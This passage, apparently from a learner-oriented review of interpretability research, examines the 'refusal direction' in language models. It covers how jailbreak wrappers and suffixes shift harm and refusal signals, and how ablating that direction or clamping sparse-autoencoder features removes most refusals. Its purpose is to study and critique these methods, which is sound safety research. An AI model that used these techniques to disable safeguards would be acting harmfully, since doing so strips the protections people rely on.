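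They first kept only the jailbreak prompts that succeeded, then averaged the change in activation from each original request to its jailbreak version. For all four attack types, this average change pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would predict, except in the earliest layers. To estimate chance, they used a comparison vector made by randomly splitting the pooled harmful and harmless prompts in half and subtracting one half's mean activation from the other's.

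Zhao and colleagues object to the usual interpretation of this kind of similarity. If the end of the prompt mainly encodes whether the model will refuse, successful jailbreak prompts will resemble harmless requests there simply because the model answers both. We could not then infer from the resemblance whether the model still registers the request as harmful. The same objection applies to the cosine similarities on Qwen 1.8B.

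The restoration test goes further because it is an intervention. While the model processed a successful jailbreak prompt, Yu and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the refusal direction with a fixed value:

x′ = x − r(r·x) + cr

Here c is the average component for the harmful requests without any attack. If that average is 7 and a jailbreak prompt has lowered the component to 3, the intervention sets it back to 7 and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. Attack success fell sharply for all four types.

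If the attacks had left the component at its usual value, resetting it would have changed little. The result is therefore good evidence that these attacks depend on lowering it, but they may also have other effects. In the earlier example, where a model refuses when a + b is greater than 4, an attack might lower a from 3 to 1.5 and b from 3 to 2, for a sum of 3.5. Restoring a alone raises the sum to 5 and brings refusal back, even though the attack also changed b. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the attacks share a general mechanism, but their description of attacks as ablating the refusal direction leaves out whatever else the attacks change.

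The test also lacks a control for specificity. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so a high enough value might block a jailbreak prompt regardless of how that prompt worked. Yu and colleagues did check general ability, and found that MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each model. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades written answers to ordinary questions, changed by at most 0.17 points out of 10.

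The MT-Bench result is puzzling because holding the component at its harmful-request level should make the model refuse some ordinary questions, which should lower its score. The paper's text refers to the restoration formula, but its table of scores labels the altered models with the abbreviation for ablation. The check may therefore have covered ablation, which should not cause refusals. When repeating the test, it would help to also apply the restoration to harmless prompts and count the refusals.

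*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports that side effect in a similar experiment on role-play wrappers, which place a request inside a fictional role or scenario. The researchers edited activations at the template tokens that open the model's reply, adding back the part of the harmful-minus-benign difference that the wrapper had removed. With the best settings, the models refused every wrapped harmful request, although the researchers had computed the edit from those same requests. A related edit, which shifted activations towards their average on prompts with one part of the wrapper left out, also raised refusals of benign requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 in Gemma 2 9B. An edit can therefore restore refusal without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

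Yu and colleagues also found that ordinary ablation, which sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, noticeably degraded Llama 3 8B in small early tests. The average component for harmless prompts in that model is not near zero, so they set the component to the harmless average instead. In Gemma 2B, one of the models in the 2024 refusal study, the harmless average is much closer to zero, which may be why that study saw little damage. Plotting the component for harmless prompts before any intervention shows which case applies. Yu and colleagues later used ablation during adversarial training as a defence.

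### The Arcadia Impact project

In *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction* (2025), Mann, Caspary and colleagues proposed that jailbreak prompts work by making the model interpret a request as less harmful. They did the project in a mentored research group at Arcadia Impact and worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B. They took harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and used another model to write harmless requests with a similar structure.

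They placed both harmful and harmless requests in two published wrapper prompts. DeepInception uses layers of fiction, and ReNeLLM uses indirect rewording. By keyword scoring, Gemma still refused 67% of the harmful requests in DeepInception and 53% in ReNeLLM. Each wrapper therefore had three groups to compare: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model answered, and harmful requests that it refused. Including harmless requests in the same wrapper was a good choice because any difference between the groups must then come from the requests or the model's response to them, not from the wrapper's text.

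#### Fisher's discriminant and the two cosines

Mann and colleagues looked for a harmfulness direction with Fisher's linear discriminant. The difference in means treats every coordinate alike, whereas Fisher's method gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group:

ψ = S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

The two μ terms are mean activations, and S measures the spread within the groups. Suppose the means differ by 2 on each of two unrelated coordinates, whose variances within the groups are 4 and 1. The difference in means is (2, 2), but Fisher's direction is (0.5, 2), because the second coordinate separates the groups more reliably. With fewer prompts than coordinates, S has no inverse, and the resulting direction depends on how S is regularised, so a write-up should report the regularisation used.

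They then built two more vectors, one for refusal and one for "pure harm". The refusal vector is the mean for refused harmful requests minus the mean for answered harmful requests. The pure harm vector is the mean for answered harmful requests minus the mean for harmless requests. Averaged over layers, ψ had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with pure harm and 0.46 with refusal. They concluded that ψ captures harmfulness and that harmfulness differs from refusal.

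The figure of 0.91 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two vectors that both come from harmful minus harmless prompts. Ignoring Fisher's reweighting, the overlap is easy to write out. Let p be the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The mean for all harmful requests is then p times the refused mean plus (1 − p) times the answered mean, which gives

harmful − harmless = pure harm + p × refusal

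For DeepInception, p is 0.67, so the definition of ψ largely guarantees a high similarity to pure harm and some similarity to refusal. If pure harm and refusal were exactly perpendicular, a weighted sum of them with a cosine of 0.91 to pure harm would have a cosine of √(1 − 0.91²), or 0.41, to refusal, which is close to the reported 0.46. The two reported cosines are compatible with harm and refusal being separate, but they don't independently confirm that ψ measures harm.

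#### The proposed harm threshold

Mann and colleagues next took each prompt's activation at the last input token in the last layer and projected it onto ψ. Harmless requests scored lowest, harmful requests that the model answered scored in between, and harmful requests that it refused scored highest. The groups separated clearly with DeepInception and overlapped somewhat with ReNeLLM. Mann and colleagues interpret the score as perceived harm and propose that the model refuses when the score passes a threshold.

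ψ favours this ordering because it includes a share of the refusal vector, so a refused request tends to score higher than an answered one even if the model represents both as equally harmful. The choice of layer and token adds to this bias. The last layer's activation at the last token directly produces the first word of the reply, so it should differ between "I cannot" and "Sure" however harmful the model represents the request to be. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for a similar reason. A better test could reuse the same prompts with the pure harm vector, which is computed without refused requests, at a middle layer.

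Steering provided the causal evidence. Adding ψ made Gemma refuse requests it had previously answered, including one for a cookie recipe, and the refusals cited potential harm. Subtracting ψ stopped some refusals, though strong subtraction often made the text incoherent or contradictory. As with the refusal direction, these results show that ψ affects refusal, but they don't show that it does so through perceived harm.

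Mann and colleagues then used a binary search to find the steering strength at which the model switches from answering to refusing. In one example, the model answered the cookie request at a strength of 2.70 and refused at 2.71. They take this narrow boundary as evidence of a threshold inside the model. But each run either ends in a refusal or doesn't, so a binary search will always end at a narrow boundary, even if the probability of refusal rises smoothly. A result in their appendix is more useful. The required strength varied between prompts, but the total score at the boundary was nearly constant. This would support a common threshold if it held for many prompts, and plotting the probability of refusal against the score would test for such a threshold directly.

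Finally, they compared each harmful request's score on its own with its score inside the DeepInception wrapper. Requests that the model still refused generally scored higher with the wrapper, and requests that it answered scored lower. They concluded that jailbreak prompts push perceived harm below the threshold. But ψ partly measures refusal, so we would expect the score to fall when refusal disappears, even if perceived harm stays the same.

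The team reports consistent results on smaller tests with Gemma 2, GPT-Neo and Qwen models. They suggest that safety training makes refusal "piggyback" on a harmfulness direction the model learned in pre-training. Their evidence, which they call limited, is that ψ was similar in the pre-trained and chat versions of Gemma in early layers, less similar with depth, and very different in the final layers. They acknowledge that two wrappers may not represent other jailbreak methods and that a single linear direction may be too simple.

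### Whether perceived harm falls

Zhao and colleagues, however, use separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and find that some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal but leave perceived harm largely intact. *Representation Engineering* had reported something similar in 2023, when adversarial suffixes had little effect on its harmfulness direction. Arditi and colleagues note that the suffix strongly suppressed their refusal direction, in contrast to that result. Both results can be true if the two directions measure different things.

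Zhao and colleagues' figures for successful jailbreak prompts show how much depends on the type of prompt and the model. The table gives the percentage that still scored as harmful at the instruction-end position:

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Suffixes almost never made a request score as harmless, while persuasive rewording often did. Templates left the score high in both Llama models but lowered it below zero for nearly half the prompts in Qwen2. Mann and colleagues' account therefore fits only some of these cases.

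The two studies differ in almost every part of the measurement:

| | Mann and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B |
| Token position | Last input token | Instruction-end |
| Layer | Last | Average over all layers |
| Harmfulness direction | Harmful minus harmless requests, all in a wrapper | Refused harmful minus answered harmless requests, with no wrapper |
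| Prompt type | Fictional and rewording wrappers | Suffixes, persuasion and templates |

Token position alone can produce much of the disagreement. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the same wrapped requests at the tokens of the request itself and at the tokens that open the reply. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, then computed the difference in mean activation between the harmful and benign requests, once with the wrapper and once without. To get a score, they projected the wrapped difference onto the direction of the unwrapped one and divided by the unwrapped difference's length. A score of 1 means that the wrapper did not change the size of the difference along that direction.

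In three of the models, when the wrapper caused the model to answer a request, the late-layer score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. A researcher would conclude from the first score alone that the model still registers the harm, but could conclude the opposite from the second.

Even when the model still refused the wrapped request, the score at the start of the reply was just 0.26–0.30. Most of the weakening therefore occurs with the wrapper whether or not the jailbreak succeeds. The plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models also had a system message that the wrapped prompts lacked. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either case and gave similar scores, so that difference is unlikely to explain the pattern.

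The high score at the request's own tokens may not mean that the model perceives harm, because harmful and benign requests contain different words. The wrapper leaves those words unchanged, so activations at these tokens would keep some of the difference even if the model had stopped treating it as important. The template tokens at the start of the reply avoid this problem because they are identical for every request.

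Another problem with the instruction-end position is that when a wrapper or suffix follows the request, the last token of the user's message belongs to that added text, which may itself raise or lower the harmfulness score. Zhao and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plain refused requests. Adding harmless requests in the same wrappers, as Mann and colleagues did, would show how much of the score comes from the wrapper.

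Chua and colleagues provide the best evidence that prompt type matters, because they compared three types using the same model, positions and layer. Persona framing lowered only the refusal signal, rewording lowered only the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as code lowered both. Once the model began to reply, both signals rose again for persona framing and rewording. The harmful text in the reply could account for some of this rise. They also measured each type at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a rise easier to find.

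Their pattern does not easily explain Mann and colleagues' result, however. Persona framing, the closest of the three to a fictional wrapper, left the harmfulness signal high. Mann and colleagues compared plain requests with requests in a fictional wrapper, but their score fell for the requests that the model answered. A more likely reason is their choice of position, layer and direction, since each choice brings the score closer to a measure of refusal.

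*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that several types of jailbreak prompt substantially lowered similarity to a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. This is independent evidence that perceived harm can fall at that position, and it partly supports Mann and colleagues. However, the size of the drop did not clearly correspond to how often a prompt worked. On Qwen 14B, one type succeeded 96.88% of the time although its drop seemed smaller than those of other types. That result fits a single harm threshold only if even the smaller drop was enough to cross it.

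The evidence therefore suggests that jailbreak prompts do not all work the same way. Rewording a request can lower perceived harm, while suffixes and many role-play prompts appear to weaken refusal more than they weaken the harm signal. Differences between model families remain largely untested because few studies apply the same prompts and directions to several models. To tell these explanations apart, a study would need to measure the harm and refusal directions at both positions, with harmful and harmless requests in the same wrappers.

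## Where in the network the direction arises

In a replication, the refusal direction comes from one layer, usually near the middle of the network, chosen because its direction controlled refusal best. This does not show where the model produces the direction. In a follow-up project, researchers can investigate which layers write the direction, which layers use it, and what the model must first represent in the request, such as fraud or disease, for the direction to appear. Layer experiments need little computing power, but their results are easy to misinterpret because the activation at each layer contains everything that earlier layers added.

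### The BlueDot layer experiments

After reproducing the 2024 result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the BlueDot participant asked whether refusal depends on a single layer. They computed a difference in means at each of the model's 32 layers, using the template token that closes the user's turn. When they ablated each direction only at its own layer, the layer 12 direction turned the most refusals into answers. Arditi and colleagues had selected the same layer in Llama-3 8B.

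The participant then compared three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench:

| Ablation | Replies not counted as refusals | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with no ablation at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The refusal score measures how strongly the model prefers typical refusal tokens at the start of its reply, so a lower score means a weaker tendency to refuse. The participant's keyword audit suggests that the few remaining refusals were scoring errors and that all three methods removed practically every refusal.

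The participant found that leaving out layer 12 made no difference, and concluded that no single layer is necessary and that the model therefore stores refusal redundantly. The write-up also suggests that refusal may be distributed across the layers, because the two per-layer conditions had similar scores.

### Why skipping one layer changes so little

The conclusion about redundancy does not follow, because the residual stream carries layer 12's output forward. Suppose the activation after layer 12 has a component of 6 along the refusal direction and layer 13 adds 1. Skipping the ablation at layer 12 leaves the 6 in place, but the ablation at layer 13 then removes all 7. Only the computation inside layer 13 receives the component. The participant would therefore have seen almost the same result if layer 12 were the only layer that wrote the direction.

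Ablation at layer 13 uses the direction computed at that layer, which is probably close to layer 12's. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so the difference in means at layer 13 equals the difference in means at layer 12 plus the average difference in what layer 13 adds. The 32 directions are therefore running totals of the same series of additions, and finding a usable direction at many layers is not evidence of many separate copies. If the directions at layers 12 and 13 had a cosine similarity of 0.95, ablation at layer 13 would leave only 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of a component along layer 12's direction.

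Another learner's project, *Refusal Structure Across Models*, compared the directions from different layers of the same model. The directions were nearly identical from about layer 15 onward, but carry-over alone could explain that. The most effective direction came from layer 9, with an average compliance score of 0.795, and the author infers that refusal is determined near that layer. Layer 12's direction scored only 0.300, although it stopped nearly all refusals in the BlueDot project. The two projects may have differed in their prompts, token positions or scoring. The layer that yields the best direction depends on the procedure, so it is weak evidence of where the model produces refusal.

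The refusal scores do not support redundancy either. Layer 12's direction may have worked better because directions from other layers contain more information irrelevant to refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found that in Gemma-2-9B, the main features in one part of the refusal direction changed with depth, from procedures such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9 to apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. Ablating a direction made of such features at every layer in turn may remove topic words early on and stock phrases later, while removing less of the signal that controls refusal.

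### Interventions at one layer or a few

A better test is to ablate layer 12's direction at layer 12 only, then measure the component along it at each later layer. The ablation must cover every token, because attention could otherwise copy the component back from an earlier one. If later layers only carry the signal forward, the component should stay near zero. If it returns, later layers have written it again from information that the ablation left in place. The experiment needs no new prompts, and the BlueDot participant's single-layer sweep already contains half of it.

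*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) compares ablation at one layer with ablation at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It measures refusal by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. On 64 harmful prompts, the average log-odds were 4.943 without intervention, −4.064 with ablation at layer 15 alone and −12.642 with ablation at every layer. These values correspond to refusal probabilities of about 99%, 2% and nearly zero. A count of refusals would hardly distinguish the two ablations, so a project that compares layers should also report a continuous score such as log-odds.

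The remaining gap of 8.6 could arise because layers after 15 write the direction again, or because ablation before layer 15 changes what the earlier layers compute. Ablating from layer 15 onward, and separately up to layer 15, would show how much each effect contributes.

In an online discussion, Arditi described a similar experiment on Qwen 1.8B that ablated the direction from a chosen layer to the end of the network and varied the starting layer. The results indicated that ablation before about layer 14 or after about layer 17 had little effect, and that ablation at layers 14–17 alone worked roughly as well as ablation everywhere. Arditi took this to mean that the model uses the direction in a narrow region, which is reasonable because late ablation would matter more if the final layers still depended on the direction. Another replication, *single direction vs low rank refusal in small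 llms*, found that the directions in this model also become stable from roughly layer 14.

The width of the region is less certain. A participant in the same discussion tried other Qwen models and found that ablating one to three layers around the source of the direction had little effect, while ablating seven or more worked about as well as ablating everywhere. A learner should therefore try several widths and starting points before claiming that refusal is local.

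### Testing for a real backup

Redundancy means that the model would still refuse without one of the sources of the signal. Suppose that two groups of components, A and B, write along the direction, and the model refuses when their sum is greater than 4:

| A writes | B writes | Without A | Without B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Refuses | Refuses | Each group is a backup for the other |
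| 5 | 1 | Answers | Refuses | Refusal depends on A |
| 3 | 2 | Answers | Answers | Refusal needs both groups |

Ablating the residual stream cannot distinguish these cases, because it erases what both groups have written. The experiment has to remove one group's contribution and leave the other's in place.

To find where the direction arises, Siu and colleagues ablated it from the outputs of individual attention and MLP components before those outputs entered the residual stream. They started with all the components before a chosen layer and repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least. They first judged how much a component mattered by the harmful prompts' projection onto the direction, and later by the share of prompts that received a harmful answer. In each of four models, 10 to 13 components remained, or 28–48% of the original set. Ablating the direction from these components' outputs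 had 88–101% of the effect of ablating it from the residual stream at the chosen layer.

Siu and colleagues then ablated all the other components instead. This had only 1.6% of the full effect in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, so refusal in those models depends mainly on the selected group. The figures were higher in Mistral Small 3.2 (17.8%) and Qwen3-4B (34.6%), which they interpret as more redundant encoding. But if the other components were a backup, the models would have kept refusing when the selected group was ablated, and they didn't. The higher figures fit better with refusals that need contributions from both groups.

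The early work on Llama-2 7B gives a clearer example of redundancy. Arditi reported that the model kept refusing after the team ablated six attention heads that could trigger refusal by themselves.

In component tests, removing one output changes the input to later components, which may then write more or less than usual. The search also doesn't always select the same group. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, a core of 8 to 12 components stayed the same and the rest varied.

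In a restoration experiment, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu first disabled the 3,000 connections between network components that contributed most to the activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 15. The log-odds of refusal fell from 4.943 to −9.734, while disabling random sets of connections left them at 4.55 or above. Restoring only the activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 15 to its normal value brought the log-odds back to 4.099, reversing 94.2% of the drop.

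Those connections therefore affect refusal almost entirely through one number per token. However, the researchers selected them for their effect on that number, so the set could be missing connections that lead to refusal by another route. The researchers also note that their circuits explain recovery from a particular ablation and may not explain how the model forms the direction from ordinary text.

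### Attention, MLPs and refusal words

Siu and colleagues found that attention accounts for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. MLP contributions were more spread out, and some pushed against the direction. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) seem to find the reverse in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. In 18 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, late MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did.

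The two studies measured different things. Weng and colleagues converted the activation before and after each component into scores for output tokens to check whether the component made refusal words more likely than words that open a compliant answer. Attention in early layers did the most to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and MLPs in late layers did the most to raise the scores of refusal words. A model could therefore build the refusal direction mainly with attention in its middle layers and turn it into words with later MLPs.

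Weng and colleagues tested this link by changing early attention outputs and measuring the effect on refusal. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their normal values removed much more of that effect than a matching reset of later attention did. Their estimate of depth is less reliable than this causal result, because token scores computed from early layers may not show a refusal signal that the model has not yet converted into words.

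The same measure gives a first idea of when refusal appears in models that reason before answering. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, MLPs contributed little refusal evidence a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but their contribution rose sharply just before the visible answer. A learner who replicates the experiment on such a model should therefore measure the direction just before the visible answer as well as at the end of the prompt. The low values during reasoning could partly reflect the choice of words, because a model is unlikely to write "I cannot" mid-reasoning even if it is going to refuse.

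### Tracing the direction back to earlier features

Identifying the components that write the direction doesn't show what they respond to. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for concepts in early layers that raise the refusal signal in later layers. The project began as a two-week research sprint, so its scope is realistic for a learner.

They took the refusal direction r from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B and measured r·x₁₅, the component of the layer-15 activation along r, at the prompt-end position. They then calculated how sensitive this number is to the activation of each prompt token t at layer 5:

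gₜ = gradient of r·x₁₅ with respect to x₅,ₜ

By itself, this gradient is only another long list of numbers. To interpret it, Lee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the f values are zero. Another language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. Lee and colleagues scored each feature by summing gₜ·vᵢ over all the prompt tokens. A high score means adding a little of the feature should increase the refusal component.

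The model answers all three of the harmless prompts tested. For a prompt about a strategy for hugging someone, the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the features with the most negative scores concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings. For a prompt about a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, the top features included some related to death and infectious disease. For a prompt about getting a client to pay for a service, they included some related to scams and concealment.

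Adding several of the top features to the prompt's activations made the model refuse, and its explanation usually matched the feature. With the scam feature, for example, the model declined to help with fraud. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal component.

Arditi later called the three prompts "very cherry-picked". The method seems to work for prompts near the border between refusal and compliance, where a small change in meaning is enough to cause a refusal, and even then it is sensitive to phrasing. Arditi does not expect it to give interpretable features for other prompts. Lee and colleagues suspect that the refusal component has levelled off on requests the model already refuses, which would leave little gradient to analyse. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily. Adding scores over tokens can hide which word matters.

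Another limit is that the gradient measures which features would increase refusal, whether or not they are active on the prompt. A scam feature can score high on an innocent question about payment even if its activity there is zero. To find the features that contribute to an actual refusal, a learner could multiply each score by the feature's activity, as earlier attribution methods do, and then remove the features with the largest products while running the model on prompts it refuses. An obvious project is to do this on a few hundred borderline prompts chosen by a fixed rule, such as how often small changes in wording alter the model's response.

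### Separating harm features from refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with prompts that the models do refuse. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and selected features in three steps:

1. At each layer, they kept the 10 features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction.
2. They estimated how much each of these features affected the first token of the reply, by comparing a normal run with one in which they had ablated the refusal direction.
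3. They kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects.

The similarity filter was necessary because the second step alone often selected irrelevant features in Gemma, such as ones for creativity or programming syntax. However, the filter also prevents the method from finding a cause of refusal that doesn't resemble the refusal direction.

They tested the features by clamping them, which here means multiplying their activity by a fixed number. Negative multipliers made Gemma answer more harmful requests, up to a point. The published conference version reports harmful answers and accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions:

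| Multiplier | Harmful answers (%) | ARC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29 | 73 |
| −2 | 55 | 73 |
| −3 | 68 | 73 |
| −4 | 75 | 71 |
| −5 | 70 | 69 |

With a multiplier of −3, refusal was much weaker and accuracy was no lower than at −1. Llama was more sensitive, and a multiplier of −1 lowered its ARC accuracy from 81.7% to 77.6%. Yeo and colleagues selected the features on the same prompts they used for testing, so these results show that such features exist but not that one set would work on new requests.

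To separate harm from refusal, they repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in every category. They called these refusal features and the rest harm features. Clamping the refusal features produced more harmful answers than clamping a category's own harm features, and clamping the harm features had very little effect in Llama.

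They then multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the closing template tokens:

| Model | Fall in refusal features | Fall with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% |

The probability that the reply began with "I" also fell, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. Yeo and colleagues conclude that harm features activate refusal features, which then cause the refusal.

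This order is plausible, but carry-over could produce part of the result. The harm features had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the refusal direction, because the selection favoured features similar to it. If a feature has an activity of A, multiplying it by −3 changes it by −4A and immediately lowers the component along the refusal direction by 0.76A. Later refusal features could fall just because the residual stream carries this change forward. Random features usually have almost no overlap with the refusal direction, and many are inactive, so multiplying those changes nothing. A fairer control would use active features with the same similarity to the refusal direction but no connection to harm.

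The labels are also uncertain. The model refused most requests in all seven categories, and every request was harmful, so a feature that appears in all of them could represent harm in general rather than refusal. One of Llama's "refusal" features has the automatic label "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict". Harmless requests that the model refuses would help distinguish the two, since a refusal feature should be active on them and a harm feature should not.

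Yeo and colleagues also compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions, which they answered. The refusal features were 73% weaker on the disguised versions in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama, while the harm features were 49% and 10% weaker. This agrees with the evidence that some jailbreak prompts weaken refusal more than the representation of harm. However, harm features often respond to particular words, and the disguised requests avoid many of them.

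### What a suitable autoencoder makes possible

Both feature studies relied on public autoencoders. If none exists for the chosen model and layer, a learner would have to train one, which is a much larger task than the original replication. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues also searched for features whose removal stops refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models are convenient for learning the method, but another general search on them would add less than testing one of the disputed steps.

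An autoencoder can also fit a model well on average and still represent refusal poorly. Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the models as they were before chat training. On ordinary replies from Gemma, these autoencoders preserved 98–99% of the model's ability to predict text by a standard measure. But their reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.86 with the original, an angle of about 31 degrees. Training the autoencoders further on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98, or about 11 degrees.

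A learner should run this check before interpreting any features, because a feature search cannot find the part of the direction that the autoencoder leaves out. If the reconstruction is poor, the learner can still use the gradient method, which doesn't need an autoencoder. This involves computing difference-in-means directions at an early layer for a few concepts, such as fraud or illness, and comparing them with the gradient. It tests only concepts chosen in advance, but it works on any open model.

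## Repeating the measurement on other models, languages and training stages

Finding a refusal direction in one more chat model adds little, because nearly every account of refusal now predicts one. Repeating the measurement is more informative in a setting where two accounts predict different results. The model must also refuse often enough for the experiment to work. Leung could not use Gemma 3 1B because it refused too rarely.

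### Before and after safety training

In an online discussion of the 2024 work, Arditi gave the preliminary view that pretrained models, also called base models, already have a harm feature, which safety training then connects to refusal. Alternatively, pretraining might produce the whole refusal mechanism, or safety training might create a new direction. Exchanging directions between a base model and its chat version can help separate these accounts:

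| Account | Base direction added to chat model | Chat direction added to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training connects an existing harm feature to refusal | Refuses | Answers |
| Safety training strengthens an existing refusal mechanism | Refuses | Refuses |
| Safety training creates a new direction | Answers | Answers |

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Without steering, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusal rate to over 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that safety training strengthened an existing mechanism in these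 two models.

LLaMA 1 behaved differently, in that ablation did not work on the base model and adding the base model's own direction often made it claim not to understand the request. Its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, while Qwen and Gemma may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT replies copied onto the web. In the LessWrong discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, a reader added that Qwen and Gemma were probably not trained on unfiltered web text.

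Some base models already refuse many harmful requests, so they are a poor "before" condition for measuring how later training changes refusal. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for a LLaMA model and 29.5% for Ministral.

Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the chat template, so Kissane and colleagues altered the template. A learner who does this should also run the chat model with the altered template, so that the comparison between the two models isn't confounded by a difference in prompt format.

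*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer, from base to instruct models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ablating the model's own direction lowered refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding the base direction made the Instruct model refuse only 8% of harmless requests. The paper also reports limited transfer for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, although Kissane and colleagues had successfully used chat directions on the base versions of these models.

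None of the three accounts predicts this combination. One possible reason is that the base direction is a poor estimate. Base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its difference in means should contain much more harm than refusal. But if safety training connects harm to refusal, adding a harm direction to the chat model should still cause refusals. Adding the direction made a version of Llama trained only on example replies refuse 85% of harmless requests, but it didn't cause refusals in the Instruct model. The direction may have been added to the Instruct model at too late a layer, or too weakly. A follow-up could fit the base direction only on requests that the base model refuses, then try several layers and strengths.

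Testing intermediate checkpoints narrows down when the direction starts to control refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed the open model OLMo through its published training stages. The base model's direction did not control refusal, but the direction found after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, did. Directions from later stages had larger effects and stayed closely aligned with that one. The stages differ in both data and training method, so the comparison does not show which of these was responsible.

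*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three training objectives on each of three models and found that each objective moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two objectives. Pretraining can also have effects that appear only later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), six models that differed only in the last part of their pretraining refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but diverged when the researchers gave them all the same preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

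The evidence that a harm feature exists before safety training is stronger than the evidence about how that training uses it. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found that four Qwen3 base models already had neurons that separated harmful from harmless prompts.

### The ARBOx comparison with an uncensored model

Kalupahana, Ravojt and Sinha studied the removal of refusal in a project for ARBOx, an alignment research course in Oxford. They started from public "uncensored" models, which they assumed other people had fine-tuned mainly to reduce refusals. They hypothesized that such a model is the original chat model without its refusal direction. The original was Yi-6B-Chat, which already had safety training, although they call it "base" in their write-up. They found that the refusal direction was strongest at layer 19.

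They ran the chat model, the same model with the direction ablated, and the uncensored model on about 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, they compared the models' probabilities for the first token of the reply, using the KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

P and Q are the two models' probability distributions. The divergence is zero when they are identical, and large when Q gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under P. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, so a write-up should state the order.

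Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open only with "I" or "Sure". The uncensored model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98, the ablated model 0.95 and the chat model 0.05. With the uncensored model as P, the divergence is about 0.01 for the ablated model and 2.84 for the chat model.

The ablated and uncensored models were by far the closest pair. Kalupahana and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning directly removed the refusal direction.

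The result shows that the two models start their replies similarly, but any method that stops a model from opening with an apology would bring it closer to an uncensored model. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability of a refusal opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. This can happen without the refusal direction disappearing, and Zhao and colleagues found signs that a refusal representation survives light harmful fine-tuning.

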